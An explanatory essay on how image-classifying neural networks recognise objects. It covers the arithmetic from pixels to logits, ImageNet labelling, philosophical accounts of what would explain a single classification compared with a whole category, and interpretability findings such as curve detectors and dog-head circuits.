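# Explaining how neural networks recognise objects: categories in general and single images

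## What an image classifier computes, and two questions about it

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, usually one name from a fixed list, such as "tabby cat" or "fire engine". Since the early 2010s the best classifiers have been neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. The constants in that arithmetic come from training on examples, so programmers don't write rules for recognising each category.

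People ask how image classifiers recognise a category such as "dog", and why a particular classifier gave a particular photograph its label. Answering either question requires knowing what happens between the pixels and the label.

### From pixels to a label

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, each stored as three numbers that give the strength of its red, green and blue light. The network in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) took images of 224 by 224 pixels, or 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers.

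The network passes these numbers through a series of layers, each made up of many units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a constant called a weight, adds up the products, adds another constant, and applies a simple nonlinear step to the total. The most common step, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, replaces a negative total with zero and leaves a positive total unchanged. For example, a unit might have two inputs, weights of 2 and −3, and an added constant of 0.1. For inputs of 0.5 and 0.2, the total is 1.0 − 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.5, and the unit outputs 0.5. If the second input rises to 0.6, the total falls to −0.7 and the unit outputs 0. A unit's output for a given image is called its activation, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next.

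Without the nonlinear step, a hundred layers could compute nothing more than a single layer can, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. The step also makes which units contribute depend on the picture. A unit whose output is zero for one photograph contributes nothing there, but it may contribute a great deal for another.

The last layer has one unit per class and no ReLU. Its raw scores are the logits, and the class with the highest logit supplies the label. A formula called softmax turns logits into probabilities: it raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all. Suppose a network with only three classes produces these logits for a photograph:

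| Class | Logit | e to the power of the logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 4.0 | 54.6 | 0.67 |
| dog | 3.2 | 24.5 | 0.30 |
| fox | 1.0 | 2.7 | 0.03 |

The label is "cat". The margin, meaning the winning class's logit minus that of the runner-up, is 4.0 − 3.2 = 0.8.

Only differences between logits count. Adding 2 to all three would multiply every entry in the third column by the same factor, and the probabilities would stay as they are. So a patch of fur that raised the cat and dog logits equally would have done nothing to decide between cat and dog. The winner's probability, for its part, depends on classes that have little to do with that decision. If the fox logit were 3.0 instead of 1.0, the probability of "cat" would drop from 0.67 to 0.55 while the margin over "dog" stayed at 0.8. For anyone who wants to know why the label was "cat" and not "dog", the margin is the cleaner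 quantity. (The probabilities also deserve some caution as probabilities. Nothing in the formula guarantees that a network is right two times in three when it gives 0.67.)

### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

Each unit in a convolutional network receives input from only a small window of the layer below, and the network applies the same set of weights, called a filter, at every position in the picture. The first layer of ResNet, built by He and colleagues, has 64 filters that each cover 7 by 7 pixels, and each filter produces a map of where its pattern occurs. Later layers combine these maps over increasingly wide areas. In the 50-layer version, the grid shrinks from 112 by 112 positions to 7 by 7, while the number of maps grows from 64 to 2,048. The network then averages each map into a single number, and every logit is a weighted sum of those 2,048 averages. ResNet introduced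 a shortcut that adds the input of every few layers to their output, so that those layers need only compute a correction. Without shortcuts, a 34-layer network made more errors than an 18-layer one (28.5% against 27.9%). With shortcuts, the 34-layer error fell to 25.0%, and He and colleagues were able to build a 152-layer network.

The vision transformer, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) described in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cuts an image into square patches instead of sliding filters over it. The patches are typically 16 by 16 pixels, so a 224 by 224 picture yields 196. One set of weights turns each patch into a vector, a list of 768 numbers in the smallest model. The network adds a second vector that encodes the patch's position, and puts an extra vector, the class token, at the start of the sequence. It then alternates between two kinds of step. In an attention step,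 it compares the vector at each position with the vectors at all positions, turns the scores into proportions, and uses these to mix in information from the other positions. In the other kind, a small two-layer network processes each position separately. After the last layer, the network computes the logits from the class token's vector alone. The paper's three models have between 86 million and 632 million weights. Because attention reaches across the whole picture from the start, the design has few built-in assumptions about images and needs more training data to compensate. When trained on about a million images, it was a few percentage points less accurate than comparable ResNets, but with 14 million to 300 million it matched or beat the best convolutional networks of the time.

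Each step in a vision transformer adds its output to the existing vector, where a plain network would overwrite it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic developed the idea for language models in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), treating the stream as the channel through which a transformer's parts pass information to one another. The stream helps researchers explain a label because the class token's final vector is exactly its starting vector plus everything the layers added, so they can split a logit, apart from a final rescaling, into a contribution from each layer. ResNets also add, but *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) points out that a ReLU follows each addition, so the contributions of early layers do not simply sum to the output. Even in a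 transformer, the layers' contributions are not independent, because what a late layer adds depends on what the early layers added.

### ImageNet and training

Most research on image classifiers uses ImageNet. The full collection holds more than 14 million images, but the name usually means the subset used for a yearly competition. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes this subset, which has 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The organisers gathered candidate images by typing class names into image search engines, then paid online workers to check whether each image contained the object. Each image has one label. The classes include 120 dog breeds but no general "dog" class, so a standard ImageNet network has no logit for "dog", and anyone who asks how it recognises dogs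 must first decide how to group the breeds.

The labels are also less reliable than they once appeared. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test images by hand and found five errors. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the validation set and judged about 12% of the original labels incorrect. They also found that 3.8% of the images show no object from any of the classes and a third show objects from several, so a network marked wrong for labelling a picture of a desk "computer keyboard" may have correctly identified a keyboard on the desk. Part of the difference in error rates probably comes from the labelling procedure. The original workers judged one proposed class at a time, so they could accept a lookalike, whereas Volkov and colleagues trained seven annotators to work through groups of related classes and revise the definitions as they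 went. The new labels will have faults too, because these annotators were not wildlife experts and could see model predictions while they worked.

The weights start as random numbers, and training adjusts them. The training program runs a batch of images through the network and computes a loss for each image, which is higher when the network gives the correct label less probability. The loss is usually minus the natural logarithm of that probability. In the example above, it is 0.40 if the photograph shows a cat and 1.20 if it shows a dog. The program then works backwards through the layers to find how a small change in each weight would change the loss, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. If "cat" is correct, the shift tends to raise the cat logit and lower the other two. It lowers the dog logit much more than the fox logit because "dog" received more of the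 misplaced probability. For their network, He and colleagues used batches of 256 images and up to 600,000 steps, or about 120 passes through the training set. After training, the weights stay fixed, so the same image always gets the same logits, up to rounding.

This procedure does not constrain how the network tells cats from dogs, as long as the arithmetic lowers the loss. The arithmetic can therefore rely on patterns introduced by the people and search engines that supplied the pictures.

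### What people use and what researchers study

Most everyday object recognition in 2026 probably comes from models trained on images and text together, though the evidence for "most" is indirect. Blair and Sexton (2025), in *Use Lens to search your screen while you browse on iOS*, reported that people use Lens, Google's visual search tool, for more than 20 billion searches a month. McHugh-Johnson (2026), in *Ask a Techspert*, reported that Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, analyses the picture when someone searches with an image in the company's AI Mode. The 20 billion figure covers every kind of Lens search, so it doesn't show what share used such a model. Research has moved in the same direction. Lin (2025), in *Vision Language Models*, sorted the abstracts of 26,104 papers from three leading conferences and found that the share on vision-language or large language models rose from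 16% in 2023 to 40% in 2025.

The simplest of these models follow CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has one network for images and another for text. Training on 400 million captioned pictures from the web moved each picture's vector towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. To classify a photograph, a user supplies class names in a phrase such as "an image of a cat". *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) explains that the model measures the similarity between the picture's vector and each phrase's vector, divides by a constant, and applies softmax. The scaled similarities serve as logits, so the margin means the same as before, but the user's wording is now part of the classifier. CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet this way without training on its labels. *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (2026) reports that this equals the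 accuracy of a 50-layer ResNet that was trained on them.

In the usual design of chat models such as Gemini, an image network turns the picture into a sequence of vectors and a language model writes an answer from them (Vo, 2026, *From Pixels to Prompts*). Such a model's logits are for the next piece of text, not for classes such as "cat". Networks trained on labels have remained competitive at plain classification. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) compared all three types on corrected labels for 625 ImageNet classes. The label-trained EVA-02 scored 90.0%, the CLIP-like SigLIP 2 scored 87.1%, and GPT-4o, a chat model from 2024, scored 82.4%.

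Despite this change in use, detailed research on models' internal computations still concentrates on smaller classifiers, such as ResNets and modest vision transformers, whose weights anyone can download and study. Even for vision transformers, *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes the tracing of internal computations as "still emerging", though a growing part of that work examines CLIP and its relatives. It is largely unknown how far findings from a small classifier apply to a system like Gemini.

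### The two questions, and the printout

The category-level question is how a network, or networks of a given kind, recognise a class of object in general. An answer to this question is a category-level explanation, and it must cover the whole range of pictures in which the class may appear. It would identify which properties of images raise that class's logit above the others, and how the layers compute those properties.

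The single-image question is why this network, with these weights, gave this image its label. The answer, a single-image explanation, has to account for a margin of 0.8 in favour of "cat" in the worked example. A category-level explanation may not explain the label of a particular image. Suppose that pointed ears raise the cat logit in nearly every photograph. That would be part of a category-level explanation, but it wouldn't help explain the label of a photograph in which the cat's ears are out of frame.

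A complete record of a network's arithmetic does not by itself answer the single-image question. Anyone who has the weights and the image can write down every calculation that leads to a label, ending with the logits, and every line will be correct. No comparable record exists for a person who looks at the same photograph and says "cat". For the 50-layer ResNet, He and colleagues count 3.8 billion multiply-adds per image, which would take about 120 years to check at one a second, day and night.

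A printout of the classifier's arithmetic would not satisfy most people who ask why the label was "cat". A typical line might multiply an activation of 1.847 by a weight of 0.0312 and add the result, 0.0576, to a running total. No line refers to an ear or a whisker, and nothing marks any line as more important than the others.

The printout's length is only part of the problem. In a ResNet with these three classes, the part for the final layer is short. The margin is a constant plus 2,048 terms, each an averaged activation multiplied by its weight for "cat" minus its weight for "dog". A reader could sort these terms by size in an afternoon and find, for example, that unit 1,391 contributed 0.11 of the 0.8, but would still not know what in the photograph had made that unit active. Researchers disagree about whether there is a shorter description of the network that would fill this gap, and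 about what an answer must contain to count as an explanation.

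## What would count as explaining one classification

Philosophers of science have argued about what makes something an explanation since 1948, when Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim published an influential logical account. In *Axe the X in XAI* (explainable AI), Páez counts at least a dozen analyses of explanation. Some of the disagreement about image classifiers repeats this dispute, and some arises because people who ask for an explanation of a label can mean quite different things.

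### Capacities and events

A capacity is something a system can do repeatedly, such as recognise dogs, whereas an event happens once, such as a network labelling a particular photograph "dog". Thompson's *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence* reviews the philosopher Robert Cummins's proposal that we explain a capacity by breaking it down into simpler capacities and showing how their organisation produces the whole. Cummins's example is an assembly line, which can make a product because each station can do one simple task and the tasks happen in the right order. This explains how a line can make cars, but not why one particular car has a scratched door.

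Category-level explanations concern a network's capacities, while single-image explanations concern particular events, and the two can leave out different details. Thompson describes research into why nerve cells with different molecular details respond to electric current in the same way. The answer is a simplified model that deliberately omits the differences between cells, because the question is about what they share. Explaining the response of one cell, or the classification of one photograph, may require the kind of detail that such a model omits.

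Páez similarly distinguishes machine learning methods that aim to explain a specific prediction from those that aim to explain the whole model. Most philosophical theories of explanation deal with particular facts or events, so they fit single predictions better. Páez considers a trained model more like a law of nature than an event because it covers infinitely many possible inputs, and Hempel and Oppenheim admitted that they did not know how to solve the problem of explaining laws.

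### Explaining the network and explaining the world

A doctor who sees a network label a mole "melanoma" could ask why the network gave that label, or why moles like this one tend to be cancerous. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan argues that people can learn about the world from a model they understand poorly, and that the model's complexity alone does not prevent this.

Sullivan starts with Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Two kinds of coin lie on a checkerboard, and any coin with more than 70% of its neighbours of the other kind moves to the nearest empty square. After several rounds, the coins form clusters of the same kind. The model shows that mild preferences could produce segregation, and one can learn this without knowing how it was coded or whether it was run on a computer at all. Explaining why real cities are segregated also requires evidence that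 people move for such reasons, and researchers gathered some only years later. Sullivan calls a lack of such evidence "link uncertainty".

She then compares three neural networks that she takes to be equally opaque: one classifies photographs of moles, one predicts diseases from medical records, and one predicts sexual orientation from dating-site photographs. Doctors already know a lot about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, so the mole network can add to their understanding. The network trained on dating photographs picked up cultural cues such as grooming, which have nothing to do with the theory about prenatal hormones that its makers hoped to support. If the three networks are equally opaque, something else must explain the difference in what people can learn from them. Sullivan bases that premise on their similar construction, not on a measurement.

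Her conclusion is about understanding moles. She grants that missing detail about a model can prevent people from understanding how it works. A dermatologist might therefore learn something about skin cancer from a network even if nobody could say why it flagged a particular patient's mole.

### Transparency of the algorithm, the code and the run

The word "transparent" is ambiguous too. Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* distinguishes three kinds of knowledge about a program. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the general procedure that turns inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of one particular execution, including the hardware and the input data. Creel gives the example of telescopes carried by balloons, in which cosmic rays flip bits of stored data.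 An engineer could know the algorithm and the code perfectly and never find the error, because it exists only in that run.

A person can have any of these kinds of knowledge without the others. For a small network, Creel notes, someone with the weights and the input could trace every unit's response to a new image and predict the label. It would still be unclear why the network had classified the image successfully and how much each unit had contributed. This person knows the code and the run but not the algorithm, in the sense of the procedure that the network has learned. (The procedure that trained it is in the textbooks.)

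### Traces, predictions and justifications

A trace lists the steps that led to the label, like a printout of the classifier's arithmetic. A prediction states what the label will be. Someone with a copy of the network can predict every label by running the copy, but this does not help them understand why the network produced those labels. The textbook example outside computing is a falling barometer, which lets people predict a storm but does not explain it.

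In *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, Beisbart discusses networks that forecast the weather. Their forecasts can be good even though nobody can tell whether the calculation contains laws, causes or anything else that would explain the weather. A scientist may trust that the calculation contains an explanation. Beisbart compares this to trusting that Berta knows where the party is when you don't know yourself.

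A justification gives grounds for accepting the label as correct, such as a vet's agreement or a record of few mistakes on similar pictures. The philosopher John Zerilli argued in 2022 that to judge whether an automated decision is justified, it is often enough to describe the system as if it had beliefs and reasons, provided that the description matches its behaviour. People usually explain official decisions in these terms too. But there can be good grounds for accepting a label that nobody can explain, and explaining a label doesn't always justify it. For example, if a network labels a husky "wolf" because there is snow in the background, the snow explains the label but gives no reason to believe it.

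### Hempel: laws and initial conditions

On Hempel's account, an explanation is a deductive argument whose premises are general laws and statements of particular conditions, and whose conclusion states the event being explained. The premises must be true, and the conclusion must follow from them. For example, an explanation of why a pipe burst could cite the law that water expands when it freezes and the conditions that this pipe was full, sealed and below freezing.

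Páez reports that Adrian Erasmus, Tyler Brunet and Eyal Fisher proposed in 2021 to explain an image classification by deducing the label from laws and conditions. The network's weights serve as the laws, together with the rule that the label is the most probable class. The pixel values serve as the conditions. They add that an explanation is still an explanation when it gets longer. If someone replaces one law with a hundred smaller laws that jointly imply it, the conclusion still follows.

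The weights and the pixels always entail the label, so every network meets this standard for every picture, including those it gets wrong. The standard therefore doesn't help us tell a good explanation of a label from a bad one.

Páez rejects the proposal for several reasons, some better than others. One is that nobody can verify the weights, because many different settings would fit the training data equally well. This is a problem for someone inferring the weights from the data, or for an outsider to a closed system such as Gemini, but anyone can read the weights of a published ResNet from its file. Another is that Hempel required laws to be general, whereas a list of weights describes one artefact. This is a fair reading of Hempel, although the function the weights define holds for every possible image. Páez's best objection is that nobody can connect the weights with the features of the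 picture, which was also the problem with the printout.

Hempel's account also allows premises that are irrelevant to the outcome. In a well-known counterexample from the 1960s, someone casts a spell on table salt and drops it in water. All salt under a spell dissolves in water, and this salt was under a spell, so it dissolved. The argument is valid and its premises are true, but the spell did nothing. Beisbart concludes that an explanation must not contain irrelevant information. The derivation of a label contains a lot of it, because wherever a ReLU has set a unit to zero, the weights that carry the unit's output to the next layer could have had any value without affecting this label, and the premises include them all.

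### Why dog rather than wolf?

Suppose Jones has paresis, a late complication of syphilis that only a minority of untreated patients develop. His syphilis explains why he has paresis and his neighbour Smith, who never had syphilis, does not, even though it didn't guarantee that Jones would develop paresis. Philosophers call this a contrastive explanation. On Peter Lipton's account, we explain why one thing happened rather than another by citing a cause of what happened that has no counterpart in the case of what didn't.

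Questions about labels usually contain a contrast, even if nobody states it. Someone who asks why a network labelled a husky "dog" probably wants to know why the label wasn't "wolf", and has no interest in why it wasn't "fire engine". In the network, this comes down to the difference between two logits. Here is an invented example, in which four parts of a photograph each add a fixed amount to three logits:

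| Part of the picture | dog | wolf | cat | dog minus wolf | dog minus cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Muzzle | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| Ears | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Collar | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Total | 4.3 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 1.9 |

The fur adds more to the dog logit than any other part does, but it adds just as much to the wolf logit, so it cancels out when the two are compared. The collar determines whether the network chooses "dog" or "wolf", while the muzzle matters most for choosing "dog" over "cat". The ears raise the dog logit by 0.4 but raise the wolf and cat logits by more, so they count against "dog".

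A contrast can also be between two pictures. If the network labelled yesterday's photograph of the same husky "wolf", the explanation has to cite a difference between the photographs, perhaps that the collar was hidden in yesterday's.

Contrastive explanation fits well with James Woodward's account of causal explanation, which Thompson summarises. For Woodward, explaining something means showing what it depends on, and so what would have happened if things had been different. If someone paints out the collar in the example, the dog logit falls to 3.5, the wolf logit rises to 3.7, and the label changes. In a real network, painting out the collar might also change what the muzzle contributes, because of the nonlinear steps. This makes it hard to obtain numbers like those in the table that measure what they appear to measure.

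### Mechanisms

A mechanistic explanation identifies the parts of a system, what each part does, and how their organisation produces the phenomenon. In a nerve impulse, Thompson's example, channels in the cell's membrane open and close, changing its voltage. Rabiza's *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* applies this approach to neural networks, where the parts might be units, filters, layers or larger groups of units. Rabiza notes that single units often make poor parts, because what a unit does in isolation reveals little about its role in the whole. How small the parts should be depends on the purpose of the explanation, and explaining a nerve impulse doesn't require going down to quarks.

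Páez argues that a network contains no mechanism, because it is a piece of mathematics and numbers do not act on one another as physical things do. Rabiza treats the units as abstract descriptions of components that ultimately belong to the hardware. The dispute matters little here, because an engineer can alter a stored weight or activation and observe how the label responds, and repeating the change will give the same result, whether or not we call the process a mechanism.

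Mechanistic explanations usually describe a network's capacities. To explain one label, an investigator must also say which parts of the network were active for that picture, and how strongly. A group of units that detects floppy ears may be part of how a network recognises spaniels, but it helps explain the label given to the husky picture only if its inactivity affected that label.

One can explain a label by what happens inside the network or by the training that gave the network its parts. Thompson quotes the philosopher Wesley Salmon on a similar distinction in explaining the destruction of Hiroshima, where one can explain the chain reaction or how the bomb came to be over the city.

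### Four tests

These accounts suggest four tests for an explanation of a label: whether it is faithful to how the network produced the label, whether people can understand it, whether it accounts for why the network gave that label rather than another, and whether people can use it to predict what the network would do if the picture were different.

Faithfulness comes from Hempel's demand for true premises. The explanation has to match what the network computed, however convincing it looks. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whom Páez quotes, points out that a perfectly faithful explanation would equal the model, so nothing simpler can match it completely. Páez therefore gives up truth as the standard and accepts simplified models that are "true enough" for their users. For a single label, the margin can help judge whether a model is true enough. A simplified model that gets the difference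 between the dog and wolf logits right to within 0.2 can account for a margin of 0.8, but not for a margin of 0.1.

Hempel's derivation fails because it is not intelligible. A person must be able to follow an explanation and work with it in a reasonable time, and whether they can depends on who they are and even on the century they live in. Páez takes an example from the philosopher Henk de Regt. Seventeenth-century scientists generally found only contact forces intelligible, but after Newton's success, scientists came to regard action at a distance as a model of intelligibility. Some researchers also make compactness a condition of understanding.

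To pass the test of contrast, an explanation must cite something that favoured the actual label over a stated alternative.

The what-if test comes from Woodward's account and the work of Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski. As Páez explains, they hold that to understand something is to be able to infer correctly what would happen if it were different. A student who has memorised that carbon dioxide causes global warming can give the right answer in an exam, but a few further questions may show that she doesn't understand it. Anyone who has a classifier can check such inferences about it by changing the picture and running the classifier again.

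One correct what-if statement is not enough to pass, though. Páez describes an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues (2021) in which some participants saw only what would have changed a system's advice. These participants were no better at predicting the system's advice in new situations than those who saw no explanation.

### Three answers to "why dog?"

A printout of every multiplication the network performed would be completely faithful but unintelligible. It would show how far the score for "dog" exceeded the score for another category, but not what in the picture favoured "dog". To find out how removing the collar would affect the result, a reader would have to redo all the arithmetic.

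"Because it looks like a dog" is an intelligible answer. If it means that the network is good at recognising dogs and this is a dog, it describes the network's reliability. Discussing a statistical version of Hempel's account, Páez points out that a reliable network's high probability of labelling a picture of a cat "cat" does not explain how it reached any particular label. The answer also doesn't explain why the network labels a husky "dog" rather than "wolf", because huskies look like wolves too. It does let us predict that the network will label a picture "dog" when a person would, but this prediction fails for the pictures that the network gets wrong, which are often the ones people want explained. The answer may still be a good justification for the label.

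"Because of the ears" is the most interesting of the three because it could be right. It could mean that the ears raised the dog logit, that they favoured "dog" over "wolf", or that the label would have been different without them. In the invented example, only the first claim is true. Covering the ears would lower the dog logit to 3.9 and the wolf logit to 2.8, so the margin would grow from 0.8 to 1.1. A person who accepted the answer would probably expect the margin to shrink. "Because of the collar" would pass all four tests if "wolf" were the alternative, but someone would have to show this, since it sounds no more plausible than the answer about the ears.

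### From dogs in general to one photograph

With these tests it is possible to set out why a category-level explanation does not by itself yield a single-image explanation:

1. A category-level explanation identifies properties that tend to raise the dog logit above the others across the whole range of pictures of dogs.
2. A particular photograph has only some of these properties, and how much each contributes depends on what else is in the picture.
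3. Two photographs can therefore get the label "dog" because of different properties, although the category-level explanation is the same for both.
4. A single-image explanation has to identify what made the difference in the photograph in question.
5. So a category-level explanation is not enough to explain the label of a single photograph.

Schelling's checkerboard has the same gap. The rule about neighbours explains why the coins end up in clusters, and Sullivan points out that the movements of one particular coin do not matter for that explanation. But the rule is of little use in explaining why coin 267 ended up in the top left corner unless we also know the starting positions and the sequence of moves.

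A follower of Hempel could object that nobody expected laws alone to explain an event, and that the label is explained once the initial conditions, here a description of the photograph, are added to the general account. This is correct if the account is precise enough to give the logits for any picture, but an account that precise may just restate the whole network, in a form nobody can follow. A simpler account will get the logits slightly wrong, and researchers have to measure whether its errors are smaller than the margins. If someone found an intelligible account that got most margins right, the five steps would still be valid, but they would matter much less, because the account and the photograph together would explain most labels. The argument shows only that the general account does not automatically explain a single classification.

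A label may well sometimes result from thousands of tiny contributions, none of which made the difference. A different objection to the fourth step is that the argument then requires something that doesn't exist. But it would still be a fact about this photograph that no small set of properties decided its label, and the category-level explanation would not have revealed that fact.

Single-image explanations also depend on general knowledge. Páez cites the philosopher Stefan Buijsman, who concludes that a statement about what would have changed an output helps only when it suggests a reasonable generalisation. Learning that the collar mattered here is useful mainly to someone who can work out roughly when collars matter. This is consistent with the argument, since general knowledge can be necessary without being enough. Explaining one label also doesn't explain the whole network. Creel describes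 a program in which a person can follow only the path that immediately produces an error message, and doubts that this would make the program transparent.

### The double-standard objection

People cannot say how they recognise a face either. A woman who spots her brother in a crowd may mention his nose or his walk, but she has no access to the process by which she recognised him, and she would also have known him sitting down with his back half turned. Nobody expects her to explain that process before she relies on her eyes.

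Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, make this kind of objection to demands for explainable algorithms. They review evidence that human decision-making also has transparency problems, and worry that critics hold algorithms to an unrealistic standard because these critics overestimate how transparent people are. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, reports a similar suggestion from Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues. They think opaque algorithms bother people more than opaque judges or doctors do because people wrongly believe they understand how other humans decide.

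In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill restates the objection as two premises. The first is that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, it is a mistake to demand that they be more transparent. Hill disputes only the second. He argues that people can live with one another's opacity because their hidden processes are stable, much the same in everyone, and comparatively safe, whereas AI systems change quickly and differ in their data, design and goals. People can imagine mistaking a husky for a wolf at dusk, but a network might make the same mistake because of snow in the background. Hill's own examples are human extinction and hidden discrimination, and he doesn't measure how uniform people or AI systems are. For photographs, researchers can measure how far networks and people make the same mistakes.

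The objection also concerns when people are justified in relying on a system. Even if Zerilli and colleagues are right that a network need be no more transparent than a radiologist, that would not show that anyone has explained the network's label. The woman hasn't explained how she recognised her brother either. Her remark about his nose is intelligible, but nobody knows whether it is faithful, and the same is true of "because of the ears".

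There is also a practical reason to expect more from an explanation of a network's classification than from an explanation of a person's. An investigator can paint out the collar, or set one internal unit to zero, and run the same network again with nothing else changed. Nobody can rerun the woman's recognition of her brother in the crowd with his nose covered, because she has already recognised him.

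## What is known about how networks recognise categories

Explaining how a network recognises a category means identifying the properties that raise the class's logit and showing how the layers compute them. Researchers have made progress on both since the early 2010s, but rarely in the same study.

### From colours to objects

Units in early layers tend to respond to edges and colours, and units in late layers to objects and their parts. The first evidence came from visualisations. In 2014, for example, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus published a method that traced a unit's activation back to the pixels, and the resulting pictures for late layers often showed part of an object. Network Dissection, which David Bau, Bolei Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2017, made it possible to count such units. A program compares the places where a unit is active with objects, parts, materials and colours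 that people have outlined in images, and names the unit after the best match.

The design of a convolutional network partly explains this order, because the windows of its first layer are too small to contain a dog. A vision transformer has no such limit, so complex features could in principle appear in its first layer. Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025), in *From Colors to Classes*, tested whether they do in four transformers with the same 12-layer design. One had learned from class labels, one (a CLIP model) from captions, and two from images alone.

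To name the units, they used CLIP-Dissect, which needs no outlines. A separate CLIP model scores how well each of 20,000 common English words fits each of 113,305 pictures. The program then finds the pictures that make a unit most active and gives the unit the word that fits them best, after lowering the scores of words that fit most pictures.

In all four transformers, colours were the largest group in the first layer and had almost vanished by the last. Textures and materials were most common in the early and middle layers, and objects, plants and animals became dominant later. Units in early layers were labelled with fewer than 100 different words, with many repeats (19 units in the first layer of the label-trained transformer were labelled "green"), while late layers had about twice as many different words. A ResNet-50 showed much the same progression, with more textures in its middle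 layers. Since nothing in the transformer's design forces this order, Dorszewski and colleagues suggest that complex features may need several nonlinear steps to compute.

These labels cover less than half of the network, because the analysis kept only units whose best word fitted better than the average for their layer, about 320 of the 768 in each transformer layer. In an earlier user study by the inventors of CLIP-Dissect, people judged that 55–80% of the descriptions fitted, and 20–30% of units had no simple description. Some concepts may also have no unit of their own. *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks* (Fong, 2020) describes Net2Vec, a method Fong and Andrea Vedaldi developed to show how combinations of units encode a concept.

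A word can also fit the pictures that activate a unit most strongly without describing what the unit detects. A unit labelled "elephant" might respond to wrinkled grey skin wherever it occurs. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) complain that the field lacks clear language for the difference between an object detector and "a texture detector highly correlated with an object". Telling them apart requires examining how the network computes the unit's activation.

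### Reading a curve detector from the weights

Olah and colleagues, then at OpenAI, spent thousands of hours studying InceptionV1, a convolutional network that Google researchers built in 2014 and trained on ImageNet. Their most detailed results concern units in an early layer that respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels. Each unit responds most to one orientation, and together the units cover all orientations.

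The main inputs to these units are simpler curve and line detectors in the layer before. Each unit combines inputs over a 5-by-5 window, so its connection to one earlier detector is a grid of 25 weights. If the earlier detector has the same orientation, the weights are large and positive along an arc in the grid and zero or slightly negative around it. If it has the opposite orientation, the weights along the arc are negative. The later unit therefore becomes active when short pieces of curve line up into a longer one.

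In a simplified version with invented numbers, the arc crosses five cells of the grid. Each cell has a weight of 0.5 for the matching detector and −0.5 for the opposite one, and the added constant is −1.5. A complete arc that gives the matching detector an activation of 1 in all five cells produces 2.5 − 1.5 = 1.0. A fragment that covers two cells produces 1.0 − 1.5 = −0.5, which the ReLU turns into 0. An arc that bends the other way produces −2.5 − 1.5 = −4.0, which the ReLU also turns into 0.

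The real weights are less tidy. Olah and colleagues obtained the grids by multiplying two successive sets of weights, which ignores a ReLU between them, and they don't know the role of many smaller weights.

Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, tested whether the units really detect curves. Many of the photographs that most strongly activated one of them, unit 379, showed clocks, so someone who looked only at those photographs could have mistaken it for a clock detector. The researchers therefore drew artificial curves and varied one property at a time. The most effective curves raised the unit's activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average for ordinary images, and changes in colour or brightness made little difference. Cammarata also sorted more than 800 image crops by hand without seeing the activations, and the crops that strongly activated the unit reliably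 showed curves.

Weak activations are harder to interpret. The unit is active on 11% of image crops, usually only slightly, and many of those crops contain no obvious curve. When Cammarata and colleagues weighted each crop by the size of its activation, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the total activation. They attribute much of the rest to labelling errors and noisy images, partly because visualisations revealed faint curves that Cammarata had missed. They found that barely visible changes to a drawn curve could shift the activation by several standard deviations.

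The best evidence came a year later, when Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, built a curve detector by setting its weights by hand instead of training it. They chose the weights by following their account of how the trained units work, and the hand-set units responded similarly to curves across a range of radii and orientations. If the account had been wrong about the main steps, the hand-set units would probably not have worked.

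Even here, the parts of the mechanism are not settled. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) describes the separate curve units as a fractured view of one quantity, the curve's orientation, which varies around a circle. A method that can assign several dimensions to one feature recovered the whole circle as a single feature. This suggests that a list of units, one per orientation, may not be the most natural description, though it doesn't contradict the hand-built copy.

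### Dog heads and cars

Olah and colleagues traced how detectors for snouts, eyes, fur and tongues combine into detectors for dog heads in later layers of InceptionV1. The network has two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. Each inhibits the other over several layers, and then both feed units that respond to a head facing either way. A unit for a left-facing head with a neck responds only if the head is on the correct side of the neck, whereas a simpler network might have responded to any jumble of eyes, snout and fur.

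A car detector in a middle layer works similarly. Its weights make it respond most strongly to car windows at the top of the image patch it covers and wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several units that mainly detect dogs, instead of keeping an equally clean car unit. This arrangement is called superposition. Olah and colleagues suggest that it saves units and does little harm as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together, because a later layer can still separate the two.

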